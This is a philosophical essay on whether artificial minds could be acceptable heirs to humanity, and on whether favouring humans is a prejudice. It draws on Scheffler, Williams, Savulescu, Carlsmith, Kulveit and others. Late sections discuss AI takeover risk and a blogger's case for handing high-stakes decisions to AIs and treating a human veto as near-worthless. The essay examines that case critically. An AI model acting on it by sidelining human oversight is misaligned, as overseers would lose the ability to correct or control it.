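Danaher's change to premise 1 is easier to defend on some explanations of why later generations matter than on others. According to Metz's *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* (2016), Scheffler's main explanation is that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to the well-being of the people who come later. Many commentators have replied that benefiting ourselves and the people we already love would be enough. Metz agrees with Scheffler that the fate of future humanity matters greatly to us, but thinks this is because we are attached to humanity's flourishing, whether or not we contribute to it.

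If contribution is what matters, artificial heirs may do very well, because a contribution needs only someone who can benefit from it. Attachment is harder to transfer, because it doesn't depend only on who could benefit. A man who is fond of his dog, for example, won't become fond of another just because it would enjoy his walks as much.

Metz's explanation fits some people better. A retired bus driver who has no children and doesn't expect anything she has done to matter in a hundred years might be as dismayed by universal infertility as any cancer researcher, though she has no contribution to lose. But contribution seems to matter too. If the researcher learned that humanity was doomed but that visiting aliens would one day use her work to treat their diseases, she would probably take some comfort in it.

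Altshuler offers a third explanation, that we care about the afterlife because it lets us partly survive. People want to leave traces that express who they were, such as books, and they want others to recognise them. On Parfit's view, what matters in survival comes in degrees, so a thought that someone has in 2200 because of something I wrote would be a very weak form of my living on. Altshuler says this requires an afterlife, "though perhaps not necessarily a human one". He doubts that other animals could provide it, because they wouldn't respond to anything individual about us. Artificial minds could, and they might read a woman's letters more attentively than her great-grandchildren would. Of the three explanations, this is the most favourable to artificial heirs. But it concerns an individual's wish to leave something of herself behind, and does little to explain the bus driver's dismay.

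### A cure, a liturgy and a theory

Someone who hopes to leave a legacy may want later people to finish her projects, keep her knowledge, practise her traditions, remember her, or value what she valued. Artificial successors could do some of these much more easily than the rest.

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops the idea that extinction would be bad because humanity has important work left to do. He distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of completing a worthwhile project or getting closer to completing it. Science can make progress because it has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen thinks art has no such goal, so it makes sense to want art to continue but not to want anyone to finish it. He contrasts his view with Scheffler's, which he thinks gives no importance to progress as such and is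 compatible with a culture that never changes.

Artificial heirs could complete the work of a mathematician who dies with a theory half finished. They could prove the remaining theorems, correct her mistakes and teach the result to one another. Because they would understand the theory, they would also preserve her knowledge, which a library that nobody can read would not do. This would give her everything she wanted if she wanted somebody to complete and understand the theory, but not if she wanted *people* to understand it.

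Perhaps she wanted humanity to get the credit. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the whole team wins even though only the last runner crosses the line. He assumes that the later runners will be human, but his comparison doesn't depend on this. A runner whom the team trained and handed the baton to is plausibly part of the team, unlike a stranger who snatches it. The ten billion minds learned their mathematics from us, so humanity has a good claim to share in what they achieve.

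Progress-value also has a limit that perpetuation-value lacks. If artificial minds completed physics while humans were still alive, finishing physics would no longer be a reason for humanity to continue. Knutzen accepts that his reason to avoid extinction would disappear if all of humanity's important work were done, and he offers it as only one of several.

A cure for a human disease is very different. Suppose a chemist spends her life looking for a cure for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, and artificial minds find it a century after the last human has died. They have completed her research, but there is nobody to treat, and she wanted people with the disease to get well. If she also wanted a world in which nobody had it, that wish came true when the last human died, though she would not have been glad. Knutzen similarly argues that we should make sure nobody goes hungry,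 but that this is not a reason for humanity to continue, because there is no hunger where there are no people.

The cure therefore depends on humans more than the theory does, because it requires human patients, though it doesn't require human heirs. If the chemist's colleagues find it while humans still exist, the people they treat are better off, and that remains true even if artificial successors later replace humans.

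A liturgy falls somewhere between the two. Scheffler thinks that by taking part in a tradition, people can see themselves as custodians of its values for the future. Much depends on whom the tradition accepts as its next custodians. At the Passover seder, Jews retell the escape from Egypt, and each person present is supposed to have the de se thought that they themselves came out of Egypt. Converts take part too, so ancestry isn't required, but they have joined the community on its own terms.

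Artificial minds that recited the words of the seder out of historical interest, even perfectly, would only be re-enacting it. To continue it, they would have to belong to the community and mean what they said. Rabbis might disagree about whether a machine could convert, and about how it could fulfil the obligation to eat bitter herbs. Other traditions have different rules, so artificial heirs might be able to carry on some liturgies and not others.

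### Readers, mourners and valuers

The novelist who will accept any readers able to understand her books is in much the same position as the mathematician. A different novelist might want readers who know from experience what it is like to give birth or grow old. Artificial readers would not satisfy that wish, but she would surely prefer them to no readers at all. This doesn't contradict premise 3, that a value is satisfied only by what it refers to, because she can also have a broader wish to be read, which artificial readers do satisfy.

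The wish to be remembered also depends less on humans than it seems to. Strictly speaking, only people who met a woman can remember her, and a century after her death they will all be dead, whether or not humanity continues. After that, she can hope only that someone knows who she was. Artificial minds might be better at this than her descendants, since few people can name all sixteen of their great-great-grandparents. But if she wants someone to light a candle for her because she was *their* great-great-grandmother, she is hoping for kin, and an artificial mind that only kept good records of her would not fulfill that hope.

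Someone might care less about being remembered than about whether anyone will still love the things she loved. *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* (2014) summarises the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's distinction, from her comments on Scheffler, between preserving the things we value and preserving the human practice of valuing things. Shiffrin thinks the end of that practice dismays us about doomsday more than the destruction of our particular projects. A sealed vault on the Moon containing every painting and musical score ever made would preserve things we value, but nobody there would value them. A society that had lost all our paintings but made and loved its own would still preserve the practice of valuing.

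Scheffler holds that valuing something normally involves believing it is valuable, feeling emotions about it that seem deserved, and seeing it as a source of reasons to act. The ten billion minds do all of this, whereas a program that repairs a cathedral roof because a schedule requires it does none of it. On Shiffrin's account, the minds might be worthy heirs even if they lost interest in cathedrals.

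If it is enough that someone goes on valuing things after we are gone, however, aliens who had never heard of us could be our heirs too. Most people would probably find little comfort in that, which suggests that they want the practice of valuing to remain in some sense *ours*. Artificial minds have a better claim than aliens, because they learned from us to care about things. This will still not satisfy someone who thinks the practice has to remain human.

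### Silicon heirs for a doomed humanity

Lavazza and Vilaça propose artificial successors only if humanity is already doomed, and they have in mind a slow disaster such as runaway climate change. The successors would be robots that learn to imitate particular people, rather than uploaded minds. The robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* similarly studies a sick girl so that it can replace her if she dies. Each robot would store a person's memories as stories, images and sounds. There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone, and people would disagree about whom to copy and which traits to leave out, so Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm decide.

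They consider conscious beings the primary source of value in the universe, and they expect these robots would probably not be conscious as we are. They still think the robots would preserve part of what matters, because the robots could pursue knowledge and treat one another well. The robots might also restart life from chemicals and steer evolution towards beings like us. But on the view that a species is a particular historical lineage, those beings would not be *Homo sapiens*, just as dodo-like birds on another planet would not be dodos.

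The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether creating such successors could produce any value, and whether beings with silicon brains would be categorically different from us. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply that even successors that felt nothing would be "active witnesses" to the valuable things humans had done. This seems too generous. A security camera can record a rescue, but the rescuer's family wouldn't think of it as a witness who knew what she had done. On whether successors would be categorically different from us, Lavazza and Vilaça cite a study in which ChatGPT-4's behaviour and personality scores closely resembled those of people from many countries. This is evidence that machines can act like us, but it doesn't show that they could appreciate what we leave them.

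Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, raises the concern that the effort of creating successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. A rogue superintelligence that threatened humanity might also stop us from building successors, and a friendly AI strong enough to protect that project could probably have protected us as well. Erler accepts that prevention may fail, so some insurance is reasonable, but he questions how much it would be worth. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if we could finish a novel that neither we nor anyone else would ever consciously read. He thinks the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

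Erler's example is convincing, at least for legacies that need an audience. If a billion machines that feel nothing process a novelist's books, she has not found the readers she hoped for. Conscious successors could really read her books, and if humanity were doomed, many people would be glad to have such successors.

This doesn't mean that the same people should accept such heirs when humanity could continue. Suppose a woman leaves money to a hospital that later closes. A court may give the money to a similar hospital if it believes she wanted to help the sick in general. But if the first hospital is still open, the court won't normally move the money just because another would use it better. The peaceful future is like this second case, because humanity can still continue, whereas Lavazza and Vilaça imagine a world where it can't.

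## Whether favouring humans is a prejudice

A court will normally respect a donor's wish to help one hospital rather than another, but in many countries it won't enforce a condition that the hospital treat only white patients. Both wishes are clear about what the donor wanted, and a substitute would satisfy neither, but she is entitled only to the first. Premise 4 of the reference argument is that people are entitled to have and act on values that favour humans, so whether it is true depends largely on which of the donor's wishes these values resemble.

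### Williams's defence

Bernard Williams argues in *The Human Prejudice* that favouring humans may express only that they matter more *to us*. Critics often assume that it depends on a belief that humans matter more than other creatures in the scheme of things. Renaissance thinkers did believe that God took a special interest in us. Without some such belief, there is no cosmic point of view from which humans could seem important, or tiny and absurd.

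A critic can still ask for a reason to favour humans, and Williams answers that "it's a human being" already works as one. If we hear that there are human beings inside a burning building, we do all we can to get them out, without first asking how clever they are. Racists who had to justify themselves seldom stopped at "he's black". They made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to keep them in charge. People who favour humans don't usually rely on such claims. Williams concedes that this doesn't clear them of prejudice, since a prejudice might go so deep that nobody can say anything in its support.

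Williams's main opponents are personists, who think that what matters is being a self-aware being that sees itself as existing over time, whatever its species. Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human doesn't. If it counts because we value it, we value being human too. If it counts because the universe is better with self-aware beings in it, personists are relying on the cosmic point of view again. Daniel Faggella, who thinks consciousness matters more than the humans who now carry it, faces the same question. But he can answer that it matters more *to him*, and Williams's argument doesn't show that he is wrong. The argument treats loyalty to humans and love of consciousness alike, so it defends that loyalty against the charge of being a mistake but gives no reason to adopt it.

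Williams ends by imagining that aliens come to Earth. If they came to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights. He finds it harder to say what we should do if they are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running a peaceful society, and offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and any cultural peculiarities that cause trouble. Some humans would collaborate, while others would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. He then supposes the aliens decide that things here will never improve until we are gone. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and would have to suspect that their own reluctance was one more prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left by then is "Which side are you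 on?"

### The parallel with racism

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer restates the charge that Williams was answering, that our bias towards our own species is in important respects like the biases behind racism and sexism. Singer also answered Williams's question, and Grau (2016) quotes his reply in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and admires its candour. Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find our removal the only way to avoid much greater misery. But if one did, he said, we should ignore our tribal instincts and be on the side that does what is right.

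Most of Grau's paper defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who develops the parallel in more detail. Savulescu points out that racists might never have offered rationalisations, and that people who favour humans might have offered bad ones, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in actual people, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it might have been otherwise. Savulescu's argument seems stronger, at least about entitlement, because a racist who gave no reasons would be no more respectable than one who gave bad ones.

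A stronger reply is that racism wrongs its victims. The donor's condition would exclude sick people because of their race. People who choose to keep having human children instead of building successors exclude nobody, because the successors don't exist.

Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary. He says that being human is a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, and that such facts have no moral weight by themselves. Grau answers that the ordinary idea of a human being is older than genetics and doesn't depend on it. Savulescu imagines that we discover half the people around us have a chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau agrees that we wouldn't mind, but says this is because both halves would be human in the ordinary sense. *In Defense of the 'Human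 Prejudice'* (Patrone 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

This reply supports premise 4 but somewhat weakens premise 2. Anyone who accepts it can no longer exclude artificial minds just because they run on silicon. But the silicon people in the example have presumably been our neighbours, teachers and spouses all along, so it doesn't follow that the ordinary idea also covers minds that engineers designed.

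The disagreement stems from different views of what reasons are. Savulescu thinks the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Williams thinks a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already moves her. Savulescu objects that, on this view, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care. Grau replies that what moves a person includes her loyalties and emotional habits, and that deliberation can use imagination, so an uncaring parent may have reasons she hasn't yet noticed. He adds that even if some reasons don't depend on our desires, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them. That seems right, because anyone who thinks parents ought to love their children regardless of how they feel already accepts that a reason to favour particular people need not depend on our desires.

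Williams is less convincing about the ideal observer, an imaginary figure who takes on everyone's suffering equally and whom some utilitarians use to correct for bias. Williams says that this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that he has left out happiness. Grau thinks that no amount of added pleasure would console a being in such torment, and compares Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who refuses to make a world happy by torturing one child. But a utilitarian only needs to count everyone's pain, not feel it, just as a relief worker can share out grain fairly without feeling every villager's hunger.

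### How much loyalty to humans could justify

Grau claims that being human can count morally, but doesn't try to say how much. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, try to find out by changing who is in Williams's burning building. If everyone inside is permanently unconscious, we feel much less pressure to send everything we have to rescue them. If one room holds a permanently unconscious human and another a benevolent alien who is a person, they think you must save the alien. They take this to show that personhood mostly explains our reaction to Williams's example. Grau would point out, following the philosopher Cora Diamond, that we don't eat our dead, so being human seems to count for something even when personhood has gone.

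Pugh and colleagues think you may plausibly save the human rather than the alien if both are persons. They base this on shared history rather than species membership itself. Humans developed their distinctive abilities over a biological and cultural past that they share only with each other. A man on a pier may save his drowning brother instead of two strangers, but sharing a race with one stranger would not justify saving that stranger instead of two others. Partiality therefore requires an attachment worth having, and they tentatively suggest that shared humanity is one. They also think it gives only a weak reason for partiality, which applies only after we have met our duties to persons of every kind.

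Even a weak reason can settle a choice if nothing stronger opposes it. The alien in the fire has a strong claim to rescue, because otherwise it will die. Minds that nobody has built can't die and have no claim to help. It may therefore take much less partiality to justify choosing a human next generation than to justify rescuing a human instead of the alien. Derek Shiller would object that we should still prefer the population that would live better. If he is right, a small extra weight for humans won't be enough.

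The appeal to shared history also applies only for a time. Artificial minds built tomorrow would have inherited our culture without having helped to make it. But in the peaceful future, they live beside humans for several generations and help to make a good deal of that culture, so the last humans would share a history with them too.

### When the outsiders can answer back

Williams thinks favouring humans over animals differs from racism partly because animals can't ask for a justification. Oppressed groups can come to speak for themselves, he argues, but animals never will, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. An artificial mind could ask why its interests count for less than ours, and could object to the answer. Participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, mentioned that this difference might make digital minds' claims to moral status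 more persuasive than those made for animals. The median forecast of the 51 who answered was that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60% of citizens would believe such minds existed.

A mind's ability to argue doesn't prove that it has interests, since engineers can train a model to plead or to keep quiet. But that ability removes part of Williams's defence. He saw this in the case of the aliens, where he says that anyone who thought it was just a question of how we should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem.

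AI may also give Williams's defence some new support. He notes that people tend to distrust group loyalty in dominant groups and to sympathise with it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans dominate other animals, but beside much more capable minds they would be more like a small nation trying to keep its language. For now, though, humans still decide whether such minds will exist, so it would be odd for them to claim the sympathy due to a subordinate group before they have lost any power.

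The larger difficulty is deciding who counts as "us". Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013) reproduces a summary of Williams's lecture in which the way forward is to argue from what we care about "and to consider who might belong with 'us'". His aliens obviously don't belong, because they grew up somewhere else, but the ten billion minds learned their songs and jokes from us. Asking them which side they are on assumes that there are two sides, and people who call AIs our children deny that. Williams may show that we can be loyal to our own group, but he doesn't say who is in it, so premise 4 can't make up for a failure of premise 2.

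### Fear of AI and preference for humans

Robin Hanson accuses people who fear AI of in-group bias. He argues that they fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to kill, steal or have worthless values. But he expects AIs to fit into our economy and obey its laws, and he expects the values of future humans to drift far from ours even without AI. If AIs are no worse than future humans in either respect, he concludes, the extra fear must be favouritism.

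The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob, unlike you, is happy to murder people and is about to get a lot of power, it isn't bigotry to fear for your children. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into our economy will share our values, and too quick to assume that laws would keep protecting humans once AIs had most of the hard power.

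On drifting values, Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't determine ours. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of whatever process produced them. For example, future beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He thinks it matters more whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they had left us alone. If the values of future humans would horrify us even after reflection, that is a reason to steer their values as well as AI's, rather than to stop worrying about AI. Carlsmith admits he is somewhat uncomfortable with how much control this would involve.

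His answer works when the AI is dangerous, but the peaceful future contains no threat like Bob. Someone who would still prefer humans in that future can't explain her preference by fear, and Hanson would be right to call it partiality. She would then need an argument like Williams's to show that this partiality is permissible.

### People alive now or the species

Loyalty to humans could mean loyalty to the roughly eight billion people now alive, or to the species, including people not yet born. The two can conflict. If AI would speed up medicine, delaying it may mean that old people die whom it could have saved, so someone loyal to the living might accept some risk to the species to get AI sooner. Her only objection to the peaceful future, in which everyone now alive dies in comfort, would be that many of them had wanted humanity to go on.

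Some people who favour faster AI development take this further and argue that if we can be loyal to beings who don't exist yet, we might as well choose future AIs, who would be more powerful allies than our biological descendants. That may be a good way to choose allies, but people don't usually form loyalties that way. A Basque who wants the Basques to continue cares about the Basque children of 2100, even though there will be more French children and they may be richer, because the Basque children will belong to a group he already loves.

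In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit writes that human extinction would also betray the dead, since countless generations struggled and made sacrifices to get us here. Some of them might have felt betrayed, but most were probably struggling for their own children or village, and few can have had a view about the species. Kulveit also says that people today have no right to choose extinction for all the humans who might live later, which is harder to defend. If unbuilt minds have no claim to be built, then humans who are never conceived have no claim to be born, so the case for continuing humanity has to rest on the loyalty of people who do exist.

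### Explaining the other side away

Successionists can say that we favour humans only because evolution made us favour our own kind. An explanation like this can undermine a belief about the world. If you learn that your thermometer reads 20 degrees whatever the weather, for example, you no longer have reason to trust it. But a preference for humans isn't a belief about some independent fact. Williams claims only that humans matter to us, which is true whatever caused it.

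The evolutionary argument works better against the belief that we are *entitled* to act on the preference. Yet evolution presumably also gave us our dislike of pain and our pity for others who feel it, and a successionist who wants as much future happiness as possible relies on those. The evolutionary explanation also fits family love better than loyalty to a species, because Hamilton's rule doesn't predict sacrifices for random strangers.

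Kulveit applies the same kind of argument to successionism. Most people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and most also want to think well of themselves. They may be sad about becoming obsolete, and they would like to be on the winning side. The idea that replacing humanity is heroic, inevitable and good relieves all of these tensions, so it could spread among AI builders whether or not it was true. It can also build on disgust at human cruelty, campaigns against racism, and the picture of AIs as our children. Kulveit suggests that AI systems may help to spread softer versions of it, such as talk of partnership between humans and AIs.

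Kulveit considers successionism false and dangerous, but says his post is about why it may spread, not whether it is true. One reader objected that somebody could write a very similar post about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he has somewhat overlapping concerns about how belief in AI doom spreads.

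The reader's point is fair, and the two explanations roughly cancel out. Kulveit's explanation still has a practical use, because people can check it against their own case. An engineer whose salary depends on building AI, and who doesn't mind if it replaces us, has reason to recheck the arguments, just as a tobacco company's doctor would if he concluded that smoking was harmless. She may still find that the arguments are good.

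### Dividing up space

Some people would like to build something close to Williams's benevolent aliens. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that we should eventually turn over most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values as they learn. The AIs would first have to show that they weren't scheming, were good at philosophy, and could handle lower-stakes work such as running a company. By then they would be wiser and faster than we are, and a human veto over their decisions would be like a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

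The essay guesses that a world that follows a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one that follows the correct view, and that a world nobody steers would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. An unsteered future would then lose more than 99% of the possible value. These figures depend on the assumption that value grows with the resources people devote to it, across whole galaxies. That assumption doesn't fit a person who simply wants humanity to go on, because she can have all of what she wants on one planet.

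This difference makes the bargain over space possible. Humans would keep at least the solar system, and AIs might fill distant regions with enormous numbers of happy digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people would give up little they care about, because their values mostly concern what happens near Earth. Williams similarly thought that if we and the aliens were too different to share a life, we might agree to live at a distance and not attack each other. Since the reference argument is against replacement, not coexistence, someone who accepts all its premises could accept the bargain.

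She might worry that the AIs would not keep their side of the agreement. An AI that pursued the impartial good would lose almost nothing by leaving us the solar system, but it might gain slightly by taking it, because the same matter could support more or happier minds. The essay suggests making an early handover reversible, which would help only while humans could still reverse it.

Bentham's Bulldog also addresses people who care about humanity and don't much mind whether that is objectively right. If you would stop wanting a drink on learning that it was poisoned, you already have a reason not to drink it. Likewise, he argues, if wiser reflection would stop you favouring humans, you already have a reason to stop. But the poison matters to you because you want to live. On Williams's account, whether a person has a reason to stop favouring humans depends on whether sound deliberation would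 lead her to stop, starting from what she now cares about. It may if she favours humans because she thinks nothing else can love, but it may not if she just wants her own kind to continue, and a wise AI might tell her that.

### What people have told pollsters

Williams starts from what human beings care about, so survey evidence is relevant. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak 2024) reports a nationally representative American survey with 3,500 responses from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% of respondents supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI and 69% a ban on sentient AI, while 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. A person can consistently support both the ban and the rights if she thinks we shouldn't make such minds but would owe them something if we did.

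Other polls have mostly measured fear. YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards", a condition that makes it easier to agree.

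In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, described by Android Central, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. People who expect that have had little reason to wonder whether AIs would make good successors.

None of these questions describes a peaceful replacement. Someone who worries about the end of the human race may be picturing a massacre and might feel differently about a future in which the last humans die old and content. Pollsters would have to describe that future and ask whether anything was wrong with it. Even then, a large majority saying yes would support premise 1 more than premise 4. Most white Americans once told pollsters that they disapproved of interracial marriage, but their disapproval didn't entitle them to forbid it.

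### A reason that others need not share

If loyalty to humans is legitimate, it gives humans an agent-relative reason to prevent replacement. A mother who wants her son to win a race doesn't have to believe the race would go worse if another boy won. Similarly, people can oppose replacement without believing it would be worse from the point of view of the artificial minds, an alien, or someone who cares only about total happiness. Williams quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who wrote that a tiger attacking him was in the right, and that he was also in the right to strike it down.

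A critic of replacement who argues from loyalty to humans can't claim that a successionist without that loyalty is overlooking something, just as the mother can't claim that a stranger ought to cheer for her son. The critic also has to accept that artificial minds, once they exist, might be just as entitled to favour their own kind.

Successionists can act on their preferences too, but building our replacements would affect everyone, including the many people who want their children to inherit the world. Kulveit says that the main ways to bring about replacement are force and trickery, and that neither would make it right, but the peaceful future does not involve them.

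Even there, a woman who wants humanity to continue can have children, try to persuade other people to, and vote for cheaper childcare or for limits on building artificial minds. But she can't force anyone else to have a baby or, once the artificial minds exist, have them destroyed to make room for humans, just as the mother can pay for her son's coaching but can't trip the boy in front of him.
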